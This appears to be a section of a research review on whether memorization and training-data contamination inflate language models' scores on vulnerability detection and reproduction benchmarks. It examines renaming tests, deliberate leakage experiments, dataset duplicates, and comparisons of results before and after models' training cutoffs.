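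In *Impact of identifier normalization on vulnerability detection techniques*, Hinrichs, Diercks and Scandariato (2025) took code from BigVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, and replaced the names of functions and variables with generic ones. LineVul, a specialized detection model, had an F1 of about 0.9 on the original code and did significantly worse on the renamed code. Llama 3 performed poorly at first, but after additional training on the task it achieved similar results on both versions. Two conventional scanners, Flawfinder and CppCheck, were unaffected, but their F1 was only about 0.1, so it could not have fallen much.

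LineVul's drop in performance shows that it depended heavily on names. It may have memorized particular functions, or it may have learned that certain projects and naming habits often go with vulnerable code. Either would raise its score on BigVul without helping much elsewhere, but only the first is memorization of individual cases. Llama 3's result shows that a language model can learn the task without depending on the original names. Larger models might still depend on them, since they may have retained more of the public code.

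A smaller test concerns repairing vulnerabilities, not finding them. In an example from *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025), the repair model VulMaster correctly added a check to prevent a buffer over-read. After the researchers renamed the variable `plenbytes` to `nbytes`, VulMaster inserted an irrelevant function call instead. They conclude that it had linked the patch to the variable's name. The test covered only ten cases, all of which the models had already repaired correctly, so the results could only stay the same or get worse.

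### Stronger obfuscation and unexpected gains

Li and colleagues tested 15 models on a much wider range of changes to 565 vulnerable code files in four languages. GPT-4o rewrote the code, and the researchers checked every file by hand and corrected errors. A model succeeded if its report included the right type of vulnerability.

In many cases, a model found a vulnerability only after obfuscation. The rates below are shares of all comparisons between an original file and an obfuscated version. The net change is the difference between the two rates.

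| Test set | Found only before | Found only after | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity (Smart-bugs) | 10.7% | 8.1% | −2.6 points |
| C++ (ReposVul) | 9.2% | 6.4% | −2.8 points |
| C (PrimeVul) | 8.4% | 7.1% | −1.3 points |
| Python (ReposVul) | 7.5% | 6.7% | −0.8 points |

On average, obfuscation lowered the detection rate by less than 3 percentage points. Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains, had the most changes in both directions.

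The averages hide large differences between techniques. Renaming alone could raise or lower the score, even in the same language:

| Model and language | Original | Renamed | Flattened | Virtualized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, Solidity | 89% | 84% | 83% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Solidity | 78% | 75% | 81% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1, C++ | 24% | 18% | 24% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3, Python | 24% | 28% | 26% | 19% |
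| GPT-4o, Python | 27% | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| o3-mini, Python | 14% | 20% | 19% | 16% |

Many of these differences involve few files. The C++ set has 84 files, so DeepSeek-R1's 6-point loss after renaming is about five files. Its fall from 24% to 5% after virtualization is larger, but virtualized code is so hard to analyze that the difficulty can explain the drop without memorization.

Li and colleagues suggest that obfuscation sometimes helps because it removes misleading cues. *RealVul* (2024), a study of PHP web applications, offers some support for this. Normalizing the code, which removes details irrelevant to the flaw, improved detection in most cases, with a difference in F1 of up to 14 percentage points. If names can both mislead and help a model, a renaming test measures only the net effect. A model could lose some memorized answers, gain others through better analysis, and end up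 with the same score.

The scoring may also explain the gains. A model got full credit if its report included the right type of vulnerability, however many false findings came with it. A model that lists more possible flaws when code looks strange would therefore score higher without understanding the code any better. Results under a looser standard, which counted any reported vulnerability as a detection, fit this explanation. The detection rate of Qwen2.5 14B on the C files rose from 39% to 80% after renaming, and it seems unlikely that worse names doubled the model's ability to find flaws. Testing repaired versions of the same files would have shown whether the model had become more likely to call any code vulnerable.

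The researchers tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot and Codex, on very few files. For each of the four languages, they chose the five files with the largest losses in the main experiment and the five with the largest gains, so a single file changes a rate by 20 percentage points. Files chosen for extreme results also tend to give less extreme ones when tested again, with or without an agent. The agents usually found more of these vulnerabilities than the models alone, but the test can't show how well they handle obfuscated code in general.

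### Why a drop doesn't prove memorization

Names help a reader understand what a program is for. A reader who sees `payload` and `msg_len` in the heartbeat function can guess which two numbers the program should compare, but has to work it out if they are renamed `v1` and `v4`. Human reviewers would presumably also miss more flaws after renaming, even in code they had never seen.

Experiments on other tasks show how much information names can carry. Le and colleagues asked models to summarize code and had GPT-4o grade the summaries. After renaming, GPT-4o's own score for summarizing whole ClassEval classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, while its score on LiveCodeBench fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. Variable names in ClassEval are typically descriptive and about eight characters long, compared with about two in LiveCodeBench, so renaming removed much less information from LiveCodeBench.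 In one example, GPT-4o correctly identified a Minesweeper game from the original code, which a model could do from the class name `MinesweeperGame` without having memorized the program. After renaming, GPT-4o only described the updates to a grid line by line.

Renaming can also hurt models that were trained on renamed code. In *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a small code model, GraphCodeBERT, separately on each renamed version of their data and tested it on code renamed in the same way. When they replaced all names in Java code with random strings, its score for finding code that matches a description fell from 70% to 17%, but its F1 for detecting programs with the same function fell only from 95% to 87%. The first task depends on matching words in a description to words in the code, so random names remove much of what the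 model needs. Vulnerability detection probably depends on names less than the first task but more than the second. The missing check in Heartbleed is visible without names, but names help to show which check is missing.

Names may matter even more when the rest of the code is hard to read. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 programs with wrong names and asked it to reconstruct readable code. When the programs were readable, the model corrected names that contradicted the code. When they were heavily obfuscated, wrong names appeared in the reconstructed code in all 13 baseline runs. In 15 of 17 runs checked by hand, the model used a wrong name in the code but described the operation correctly in its comments. The study covered only two programs and did not test vulnerability finding. Still, it suggests that misleading names and restructured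 code may interact, so a test that applies both at once can't separate their effects.

### Comparing the loss on old and new vulnerabilities

A control can help to separate memory from the ordinary usefulness of names. Researchers would measure the renaming loss twice, once on CVEs that were public before the model's training cutoff and once on CVEs disclosed after it. The second loss estimates how much renaming costs when the model can't have memorized the advisory or the fix. The control subtracts it from the first:

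D = (old original − old renamed) − (new original − new renamed)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model is tested on 200 old and 200 new CVEs:

| Invented example | Original names | New names | Renaming loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old CVEs | 60% | 42% | 18 points |
| New CVEs | 45% | 37% | 8 points |

Here D is 18 − 8, or 10 percentage points. The model lost 8 points on vulnerabilities it could not have memorized, so the 18-point drop on the old CVEs should not be attributed entirely to memorization. The original scores differ by 15 points, but part of that gap might exist because the new CVEs are harder. The gap can also be reversed, as in *JavaVulBench* (2026), where the four strongest commercial models had a higher F1 on CVEs published after their cutoffs. The formula removes differences in difficulty as long as they affect the original and renamed versions equally.

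That condition may not hold. If the old CVEs come from projects whose code uses more descriptive names, renaming will lower their scores more even without memorization. D also depends on the starting scores. Suppose renaming removed a fifth of the score in each group, so that 60% became 48% and 45% became 36%. D would be 3 points, although the relative loss was the same. In the main example, the relative losses are 30% and 18%, so the starting scores don't fully explain the difference. Researchers should report absolute and relative losses, and choose old and new CVEs with a similar mix of languages, projects and weakness classes.

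D can also understate the effect of memorization. Vulnerable code is usually older than its CVE, so familiar names might help on the new cases too. More importantly, renaming may not remove all recognition. *ALIAS* (2026) studied this with specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how systems should behave. After additional training on particular tasks, the models assigned a higher probability to the correct specifications, and renaming removed only about half of that increase, which shows that familiarity can survive renaming. Renaming also lowered correctness on tasks the models had not seen, by 4.9 percentage points for a Qwen model and 1.3 points for a Gemma model, so it can reduce performance even without familiarity.

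Sampling error is also a problem. Suppose that, among the 200 old CVEs in the example, renaming turned 44 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right. Among the 200 new ones, it turned 28 right answers wrong and 12 wrong answers right. These counts give the losses of 18 and 8 points, and the 95% confidence interval for D would run from about 1 to 19 points. With the same proportions but only 50 CVEs in each group, it would run from about −8 to 28, so the test could not show whether memorization had any effect.

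A brief search found no published result of this comparison for vulnerability detection. The nearest result is for repairing ordinary bugs. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) compared models on original and altered versions of bugs from Defects4J and the more recent GitBug-Java. The models' performance fell more on Defects4J, where Ramos and colleagues had found the strongest signs of memorization. Renaming was among the most harmful changes and significantly reduced the performance of Claude 3.7. For three open models, the losses also had small to medium correlations with the code's familiarity, measured by NLL. Memorization would produce this pattern, but the two collections may differ in other ways, and repairing a bug is a different task from finding a vulnerability.

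*CheckerBench* (2026) is closer in subject. It tests whether AI agents can write checkers, programs that search code for a particular kind of flaw. Its protocol for measuring the effect of prior exposure starts from 100 CVEs and pairs original tasks with versions that look different but preserve the flaw and its fix. It also has models name the CVE, and counts a correct answer as a sign of familiarity with the case, not as proof of a memorized solution. To calculate D from such pairs, researchers would have to divide the CVEs by disclosure date for each model. An even split would leave 50 in each group, so a difference of 10 points could easily be chance.

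## How much does a score rise when test cases are known to be in the training data?

Researchers can only infer from renaming tests what a model was trained on. With controlled leakage, they know because they add the test cases to the training data themselves, and they compare the scores with and without them. In the main experiment of this kind on vulnerability detection, the scores rose steeply. In a later study, models did not score consistently higher on CVEs that occurred in their training data than on CVEs that didn't. The two results are compatible, because the models in the first study were trained ten times on the exact test cases with their labels, while the training data in the second often shared only a CVE number with the test.

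### Adding test cases on purpose

Evertz and colleagues used Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, three public collections of C and C++ functions labeled as vulnerable or harmless. They split each collection into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, then fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small code model with 220 million parameters, to predict the labels. Fine-tuning is additional training on a specific task after pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text and code. For each collection, the researchers trained one model without leakage and five others with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the test set added to the training data.

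Leaking 20% of the test set into the training data raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for vulnerable and harmless functions, by 0.08 to 0.11. The score rose almost linearly with the share leaked. If the rise were exactly linear, leaking the whole test set would add 0.40 to 0.55.

The size of the gain and the straight line both fit the mixture formula if leaking a case improves the model's answer only on that case. If the model would label half of the leaked functions correctly without the leak and labels all of them correctly with it, a 20% leak adds 10 percentage points of accuracy.

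The leaked functions also enlarge the training set, which could explain some of the gain. Adding the same number of new functions from outside the test set instead would have measured this effect. The effect is probably small, since a 20% leak makes the training set only 7% larger.

The set-up also favored memory over analysis. CodeT5+ read only the first 512 tokens of each function, and the share of vulnerable functions longer than that ranges from 42% in Devign to 65% in PrimeVul. In CVE-2014-2669, a flaw in the PostgreSQL database, the faulty multiplication starts at token 692. A model with this limit doesn't receive the faulty code, but it could still give the right answer if it had learned the label from a leaked copy.

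Evertz and colleagues describe their effect sizes as illustrative lower bounds. But the true effect for commercial models could just as well be smaller, because their exposure to the test cases in training was probably much weaker.

### Ten labeled passes and one passing mention

In the 20% leak, one in 16 training examples was a test case. The model saw each of these cases ten times, with its label and in the same format as the test. It was tested directly after this training. During pre-training, a model may see a vulnerable function once among trillions of tokens, without a label, and then train on much other material.

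Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured how much the number of exposures matters in pre-training. They trained models from scratch and inserted questions from seven general benchmarks, such as MMLU and HellaSwag, at random points in the data. These are some of the resulting accuracies:

| Model size | Not inserted | Inserted 4 times | Inserted 12 times | Inserted 144 times |
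|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 774 million parameters | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

Bordt and colleagues estimate from the 774-million-parameter model that including test questions in the training data once could raise the score by as much as 3 percentage points. A set of 10,000 questions inserted once would make up about 0.003% of that model's training data. The test cases in the 20% leak made up a share roughly 2,000 times as large.

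The models in the table were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, known as the Chinchilla ratio. Developers now often use ten times as much data or more, which weakens the effect. When Bordt and colleagues inserted questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model and then continued with new data for five times the Chinchilla amount, even 144 exposures no longer affected accuracy. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a replication, also found substantial forgetting, although the effect of 144 exposures was still statistically detectable at that point. Forgetting was incomplete when Bordt and colleagues kept training on the same 100 million tokens instead of new data. Fine-tuning for ten passes over one small collection is much closer to this repeated training than to training on new data.

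Models may forget famous vulnerabilities less than others. Test questions spread evenly over the training run left a stronger effect than those concentrated at the beginning or the end. Material about Heartbleed probably appears throughout a model's training, though mostly not as exact copies.

The effect also depends on how much the model has to write. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, put copies of a mathematics test that requires full written solutions into the pre-training data of models with up to 344 million parameters. Up to ten copies had almost no effect, but around 100 copies raised scores to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to those of models that had never seen the test. A vulnerability test that asks only for "vulnerable" or "safe" is closer to the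 multiple-choice questions, so a few exposures may be enough to raise its scores. A test that asks for a full explanation of the flaw might require more.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six complete benchmarks. The model's average score was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% when it was fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples instead. Leaking every test case therefore raised the score by 10.8 points, while CodeT5+ gained about as much from a fifth of its test cases. The tasks are too different to attribute this gap to the number of passes alone.

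### CVEs that occur in the fine-tuning data

*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) presents CWE-Trace, a test built from 417 Linux kernel CVEs. Each CVE contributes a vulnerable and a repaired version of the code, giving 834 samples. The samples include related functions and type definitions when these are needed to understand the flaw. Of these samples, 628 come from CVEs from 2024 or earlier and 206 from CVEs from 2025.

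The study tested eight models as released and 15 fine-tuned variants, made by training Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1 32B separately on each of five vulnerability collections. The models had to say whether a code sample was vulnerable, first without help and then with a hint naming a weakness class to check for. The overall score averages the results on vulnerable and repaired code in both settings. Guessing would give 50%, and a missing answer counts as wrong.

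About 60% of the older CVEs also occur in at least one of the five collections. If the models had memorized useful material about them, fine-tuning should have helped more on these CVEs than on the rest. It didn't do so consistently:

- Qwen3-4B improved slightly less on the CVEs it had seen. After training on the data behind the LineVul detector, it gained 33.2 points on those and 36.0 on the others.
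- Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed on the CVEs it had seen and got worse on the others.
- DeepSeek-R1 32B got worse on both.

Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that contamination gave no measurable advantage. However, the Llama result is in the direction one would expect from memorization, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the comparison, which for LineVul uses only about 50 CVEs. The changes reported for DeepSeek may also partly reflect model size, because they match the difference between the printed scores of an untuned model listed at 7 billion parameters and a fine-tuned one listed at 32 billion.

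### Why a shared CVE number may not be a leak

The paper's best explanation for the missing advantage is that a CVE number is a poor guide to which code a model has seen. Many collections attach the CVE number to every function changed in the fixing commit. If a commit repairs one function and adjusts five others that call it, the collection may list all six under the same number, though only one had the flaw. Training on the other five doesn't teach a model that the sixth is flawed.

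The training data may also contain only safe code for a CVE. Zibaeirad and Vieira checked eight overlapping CVEs in the LineVul data and found that all eight vulnerable functions were in the part held out from training, so the model was trained only on safe code under these CVE numbers. If that code was the repaired version of the same function, training could have made the model more likely to call the vulnerable version safe. In MegaVul, another of the collections, the CVE numbers often belonged to different functions in other parts of the kernel.

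The labels were also a problem. Across the overlapping CVEs, safe functions outnumbered truly vulnerable ones by 51 to 1 in the original data, and about 31% of the overlapping samples had the wrong weakness class.

From these findings, the paper derives its most striking claim, that 84% of the overlapping samples carry no usable signal for memorization. The claim doesn't follow from the printed counts. It combines two exclusions: samples with a wrong weakness class, and all samples from LineVul. Together they give:

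| Overlapping samples | Number | Share of 281 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weakness class | 88 | 31% |
| From LineVul | 49 | 17% |
| In both groups | 11 | 4% |
| In at least one group | 126 | 45% |
| In neither group | 155 | 55% |

Even if the two groups didn't overlap, they would cover at most 137 of the 281 samples, or 49%. The correct share without a usable signal is therefore 45% on the paper's assumptions.

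Those assumptions are generous too. The LineVul exclusion extends a finding from eight CVEs to all 49 samples. A wrong weakness class would mislead a model that has to name the class, but a function labeled vulnerable with the wrong class still gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question. The 51-to-1 ratio can't account for the rest, because the paper describes it as diluting the signal without removing it. The explanation is sound for many CVEs, but it doesn't show that nearly all of the overlap was harmless.

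### What near-chance scores can show

The untuned CodeLlama had the best overall score in CWE-Trace, 52.1%, so the untuned models had almost no success that memory could explain. This limits how far the result applies to models with high scores, which may owe part of those scores to exposure.

Memorization can raise a low score, as it did for CodeT5+. But most models in CWE-Trace strongly tended to give one answer regardless of the code. Without a hint, DeepSeek-R1 correctly labeled 96.1% of the older vulnerable samples but only 4.5% of the repaired ones. GPT-4.1-mini showed the opposite pattern, correctly labeling 5.7% of the vulnerable samples and 93.6% of the repaired ones. A model that gives the same answer for both versions gets one right, so it scores 50% on any set of pairs, whether or not they were in its training data.

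Llama 3.1 8B allows a more direct check because it was fine-tuned on PrimeVul, the source of 88 of the overlapping samples. Without a hint, it labeled only about three of the 314 older vulnerable samples as vulnerable. It would have found far more if it had memorized the 88 with the correct label.

The model apparently hadn't learned its training examples. The researchers trained for a single pass and used LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small number of trainable parameters. They repeated PrimeVul's vulnerable examples 15 to 20 times within that pass to balance the data, so the exposure wasn't necessarily weak. Yet they report that accuracy on a balanced check stayed near chance, even on the training data. A model that can't reproduce the labels of its training examples would gain little from having those examples in a test. The experiment therefore shows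 that this kind of fine-tuning produced no useful memory, but it doesn't rule that out in models that learned their training data well.

Newer and larger models also struggle with patched pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven models on pairs from six sources in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. To get a pair right, a model had to flag the vulnerable function and clear the repaired one. On 200 pairs from PrimeVul, Claude Opus 4.8 got 9% right, GPT-5.2 got 8% and Grok 4.3 got 18%. A model that flags each function at random with probability p would get p × (1 − p) of the pairs right, which is at most 25%. The models did worse than 25% mainly because they often gave both versions the same answer.

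PrimeVul had been public since 2024, so these models may well have trained on some of its fixes. Whatever they retained did not help them much in this test, though it could still be stored in the models. Cichoń and Dmitruk examined the internal activations of open models, the numbers a model computes while it processes code. On pairs of similar length, a simple classifier trained on these numbers ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one 78% of the time, while the models' own verdicts were at or only slightly above chance. If a model's activations can contain the difference between two versions without its answer reflecting it, the model may also fail to use a memorized fix.

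### Older and newer CVEs in CWE-Trace

CWE-Trace also allows a comparison by date. If the models had relied on memory, their scores should have been higher on the older CVEs. The averages hardly differ, except for DeepSeek-R1:

| Models | CVEs up to 2024 | CVEs from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight untuned models | 44.3% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, five fine-tuned variants | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five fine-tuned variants | 38.7% | 38.1% |
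| DeepSeek-R1 32B, five fine-tuned variants | 40.3% | 32.9% |

Missing answers explain much of the drop for DeepSeek-R1. The score of the variant trained on Devign fell the most, from 46.4% to 22.1%, while the share of questions it answered fell from 96% to 50%. Memory of the fine-tuning data can't have caused this drop, because Devign contains no kernel code. According to *From Lab to Reality* (Lu and Lagaisse, 2025), it contains only functions from FFmpeg and QEMU.

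The stable averages are weak evidence against memorization because scores near chance on the older CVEs have little room to fall. The older group also includes CVEs from 2023 and 2024, which were as new to CodeLlama as those from 2025 because its training data ends around September 2022.

Differences between the older and newer CVEs can even make a model look better on the newer ones. When GPT-4.1-mini had to rank possible weakness classes, its mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right class always comes first, 0.5 if it always comes second) rose from 0.06 on the older CVEs to 0.28 on those from 2025. Zibaeirad and Vieira attribute much of this rise to the 2025 CVEs having fewer classes, 19 instead of 74.

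### Duplicates in training and test sets

Test cases can also leak into the training data by accident, through duplicates. Researchers commonly split a collection at random into training and test data. If a function occurs twice, one copy may end up in each set, and the model is then tested on a function it has already seen in training, along with its label. If 70% of the data is in the training set, a test function with one other copy in the collection has a 70% chance of having that copy in the training set. With two other copies, the chance that at least one is in the training set rises to 91% (1 − 0.3²).

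*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) counted duplicates in seven public collections. In CVEfixes, 54% of the pairs of vulnerable and repaired code were redundant copies, while PrimeVul and CleanVul had none. However, 69.8% of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities also appear in DiverseVul, so a researcher who trains a model on DiverseVul and tests it on PrimeVul may believe the test is independent when the model has already seen most of its cases.

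These counts include copies that differ only in spaces and line breaks but miss copies with a renamed variable or a changed comment. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), which searched pre-training data for 83 software engineering benchmarks, instead used an algorithm that detects near-duplicates and had people check the matches.

### Learning the collection instead of the task

A model can score well on functions from the collection it was trained on even if the test set contains no duplicates of the training data, because functions from one collection often share projects, coding habits and labeling errors. For example, if most vulnerable functions in a collection are long and come from one image library, a model can score well by learning to flag long functions from that library. Such a score is weak evidence of how well the model would do on other code.

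Li, Bui and colleagues measured how well detectors transfer to other code. They built BenchVul, a test with 50 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions for each of 25 dangerous weakness classes, and removed any overlap with the training data. They also built TitanVul, a training set of 38,863 vulnerable functions with their fixes, by combining the seven collections and using language models to filter out doubtful cases. UniXcoder, a small code model, achieved these accuracies after training on each collection:

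| Training data | Test from the same collection | BenchVul | BenchVul, C and C++ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.776 | 0.519 | 0.552 |
| CVEfixes | 0.713 | 0.607 | 0.621 |
| VulnPatchPairs | 0.595 | 0.523 | 0.517 |
| SafeCoder | 0.713 | 0.716 | 0.676 |
| CleanVul | 0.665 | 0.695 | 0.674 |
| DiverseVul | 0.588 | 0.619 | 0.697 |
| PrimeVul | 0.549 | 0.64 | 0.706 |
| TitanVul | 0.584 | 0.767 | 0.730 |

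The BigVul model's score fell 26 percentage points, to close to chance. On BenchVul, it flagged 91% of the vulnerable functions, but only 51% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable, so it was flagging almost everything. Restricting the test to C and C++, the languages in BigVul, made little difference.

But with five of the eight training sets, UniXcoder scored higher on BenchVul than on the collection it was trained on. The difference between the two scores also depends on how difficult and how accurately labeled each test is, so it can't be used to estimate inflation. For instance, a model may learn something useful from PrimeVul and still score poorly on PrimeVul's hard pairs.

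Lu and Lagaisse also trained four specialized detectors on each of four collections and found that they did poorly on the others. Two of the detectors did much worse still on VentiVul, a new set of 200 Linux and Chromium CVEs. Part of such a drop can come simply from a lower share of vulnerable functions, which is about 46% in Devign and 2% in VentiVul. A detector that finds 80% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones in both sets would have an F1 of 0.79 on Devign and 0.14 on VentiVul.

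TitanVul's high score on BenchVul has a similar complication. Both sets come from the same seven collections and were filtered by language models, so they may resemble each other even without shared functions. In a further experiment, Li, Bui and colleagues used a system of language models to add artificial vulnerabilities to TitanVul, which raised UniXcoder's accuracy from 0.767 to 0.874. The resemblance is even closer in this experiment, because the same system had written the BenchVul cases for weakness classes with too few real examples. For hard-coded credentials, the combined collections contained only 21 real samples, so at least 29 of BenchVul's 50 vulnerable functions in that class are artificial. Accuracy in that class rose from 0.60 to 0.83, and some of that gain may come from learning how the generator writes code.

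## Do models do worse on vulnerabilities disclosed after their training cutoff?

Several studies have compared models' scores on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after their training cutoffs, and none found a clear overall drop on the later ones. The comparison is useful because a model can't have memorized an advisory written after its training data ended. But the newer groups of test cases were mostly small and often differed from the older ones in more than their dates, so memory could still account for a good part of some scores.

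A drop after the cutoff suggests that exposure helped with the older cases. It would be a mistake to read it as a sign that nothing leaked, because without leakage two equally hard groups should get about the same score. Let a be the share of older cases that the model has seen, b the share of newer ones, and s1 and s0 its success rates with and without exposure, as before. If the groups are equally hard, then

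older score − newer score = (a − b) × (s1 − s0)

With a perfect cutoff, b is zero and the difference equals the inflation in the older group. In the earlier example, a model had seen 60% of the cases and exposure added 12 percentage points to its score. The difference would be 12 points with a perfect cutoff, but only 9 if the model had also seen 15% of the supposedly newer cases. A difference of zero can mean that exposure doesn't help, that the model saw few of the older cases, that it saw many cases in both groups, or that the newer cases were easier.

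### CyberGym's comparison

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest published comparison of this kind. Its benchmark has 1,507 tasks from 188 open-source projects, all based on vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz found between 2017 and April 2025. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs and records which ones make them crash. In the main task, an AI agent gets the vulnerable code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one.

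The researchers tested eleven models and compared the dates for the four that had more than 50 post-cutoff tasks. The last column follows from their counts:

| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | 95% interval for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | −7.7 to 6.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 0.0 to 8.2 points |
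| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | −5.4 to 5.0 points |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | −3.2 to 2.4 points |

Three of the four models did slightly better on the newer tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has a limited effect on the benchmark.

GPT-4.1's numbers show how little such a result can exclude. Its score was 4.1 percentage points lower on the newer tasks. The standard error of that difference is

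√(0.0974 × 0.9026 / 1365 + 0.0563 × 0.9437 / 142) = 0.021

or 2.1 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 0 to 8 points. (Newcombe's method, which copes better with small counts, gives −1 to 7.) The 142 newer tasks contribute 85% of the variance, so adding more old tasks would hardly narrow the interval.

If the two observed rates were exactly right and the groups differed only in exposure, GPT-4.1 would have scored 5.6% on the whole benchmark without exposure instead of 9.4%, and memorization would account for 40% of its score. But the difference between the groups amounts to only about six tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 8 of the newer tasks, and it would have solved 14 at its success rate on the older ones. Even if memorization had doubled its score on the older tasks, a statistical test with groups of this size would have missed the difference about half the time.

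The results for the other three models are inconclusive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval includes a drop of 6.5 points, more than half its score. The o4-mini result provides little evidence about memory or skill, because the model often asked the user for confirmation and then stopped. All four models were also tested on largely the same newer tasks, so their results aren't independent evidence.

Wang and colleagues also argue that reproducing a vulnerability takes complex reasoning that isn't in any public text. That is plausible for their main task, because the agent is given a description of roughly where the flaw is and what causes it, so a memorized advisory would add little. A memorized crashing input would help, but many of these are long binary files. Since the agent starts with that description, the comparison provides little evidence about tests in which the model has to find the flaw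 itself.

In CyberGym's harder setting, which omits the description, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of all tasks and the same share of the newer ones (5 of 142). But with only five successes, the 95% interval for the newer tasks runs from about 1.5% to 8%. The researchers also cite the low overall scores as evidence against contamination. Low scores limit how many points memory can have added, but memory could still account for much of the score.

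### CyberGym scores in 2026

Models now do far better on CyberGym than they did in the original paper. The best result there was 22.0%, by GPT-5 with high reasoning effort on a sample of 300 tasks. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, passed 1,286 of the 1,507 tasks (85.3%) with one attempt per task and no web search.

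A date comparison would be more informative at higher scores, because the interval would be smaller relative to the score. At a score of around 85%, a group of 142 newer tasks gives an interval of about 6 points either way, or 7% of the score. GPT-4.1's interval of 4 points either way was more than 40% of its score.

However, the original tasks are now too old for many models. According to Wang and colleagues, developers have used CyberGym in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, for Claude, Kimi and GLM models. The newest task dates from April 21, 2025. If a model's training data runs past that day, all 1,507 tasks predate its cutoff, and there are no later tasks to compare them with. Repeating the 2025 analysis with current models would require newer vulnerabilities.

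GLM-5.3's results still help show whether the older and newer tasks are equally hard. CyberGym took 1,368 of its tasks from a collection called ARVO, which ends in July 2024, and added 139 more recent ones. GLM-5.3 passed 84.6% of the ARVO tasks and 92.1% of the recent ones. Its training data probably covers both periods, so a difference in exposure is unlikely to explain the gap, and the recent tasks were apparently easier for it.

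These 139 tasks must be nearly the same as GPT-4.1's 142 post-cutoff tasks. If they were also easier for the 2025 models, equal scores before and after the cutoff would hide an effect of memorization. The size of that effect is hard to estimate. GLM-5.3's odds of passing were about 2.1 times as high on the newer tasks as on the older ones. If the same factor applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 11.9% on the older tasks, its expected score on the newer ones would be 22%, but it scored 12.5%. GPT-4.1's expected score would be 19%, but it scored 5.6%.

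This calculation is too crude to show that memory made the difference. Tasks that are easy for a model that passes 85% of them may not be easy for one that passes 10%. Some of the older tasks are also faulty, which affects strong models in particular because weak ones rarely get far enough for the faults to matter. Ding and Wu found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks (22.4%). In many of these, the supposedly repaired version still contains part of the flaw, so an input that correctly triggers it may crash both versions and count as a failure. Inputs that crashed both versions account for about half of GLM-5.3's gap between the two collections (10.2% of ARVO tasks against 6.5% of recent ones).

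A model can also pass a task without reproducing the intended vulnerability. In one task based on HarfBuzz, a library for laying out text, GLM-5.3's input triggered an unrelated flaw in another part of the library. It passed because the repaired version also fixed that flaw. Ding and Wu judged that 89 of the 1,286 passes were of this kind, although nobody has independently checked their judgments. A model that passes this way has found a real flaw, but its pass did not come from remembering the intended one.

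### Better scores on newer vulnerabilities

*JavaVulBench* reports higher scores after the cutoff for most models. Its date-based test set contains 12,139 Java methods (functions that belong to a class) connected with CVEs published from July 2023 on. For each model, the benchmark separates methods whose CVE appeared before the cutoff from the rest. To save money, the researchers tested the commercial models on a sample of 200 methods. The results for the four strongest were:

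| Model | Cutoff | Share of test set before cutoff | F1, all cases | F1, after cutoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 12% | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | June 2024 | 32% | 0.296 | 0.323 |
| DeepSeek V3 | July 2024 | 44% | 0.302 | 0.286 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | March 2025 | 59% | 0.444 | 0.480 |

The paper's text says that all four models gained on the newer cases, but its table shows a small loss for DeepSeek V3. Three of four weaker models gained, and one stayed the same.

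These differences are too small to interpret with so few cases. If the sample has the same composition as the full data, about 81 of Claude Sonnet 4's 200 methods date from after its cutoff. About 17% of the methods in the benchmark are vulnerable, so about 14 of those 81 would be vulnerable. One more correct detection would raise recall by about 7 percentage points.

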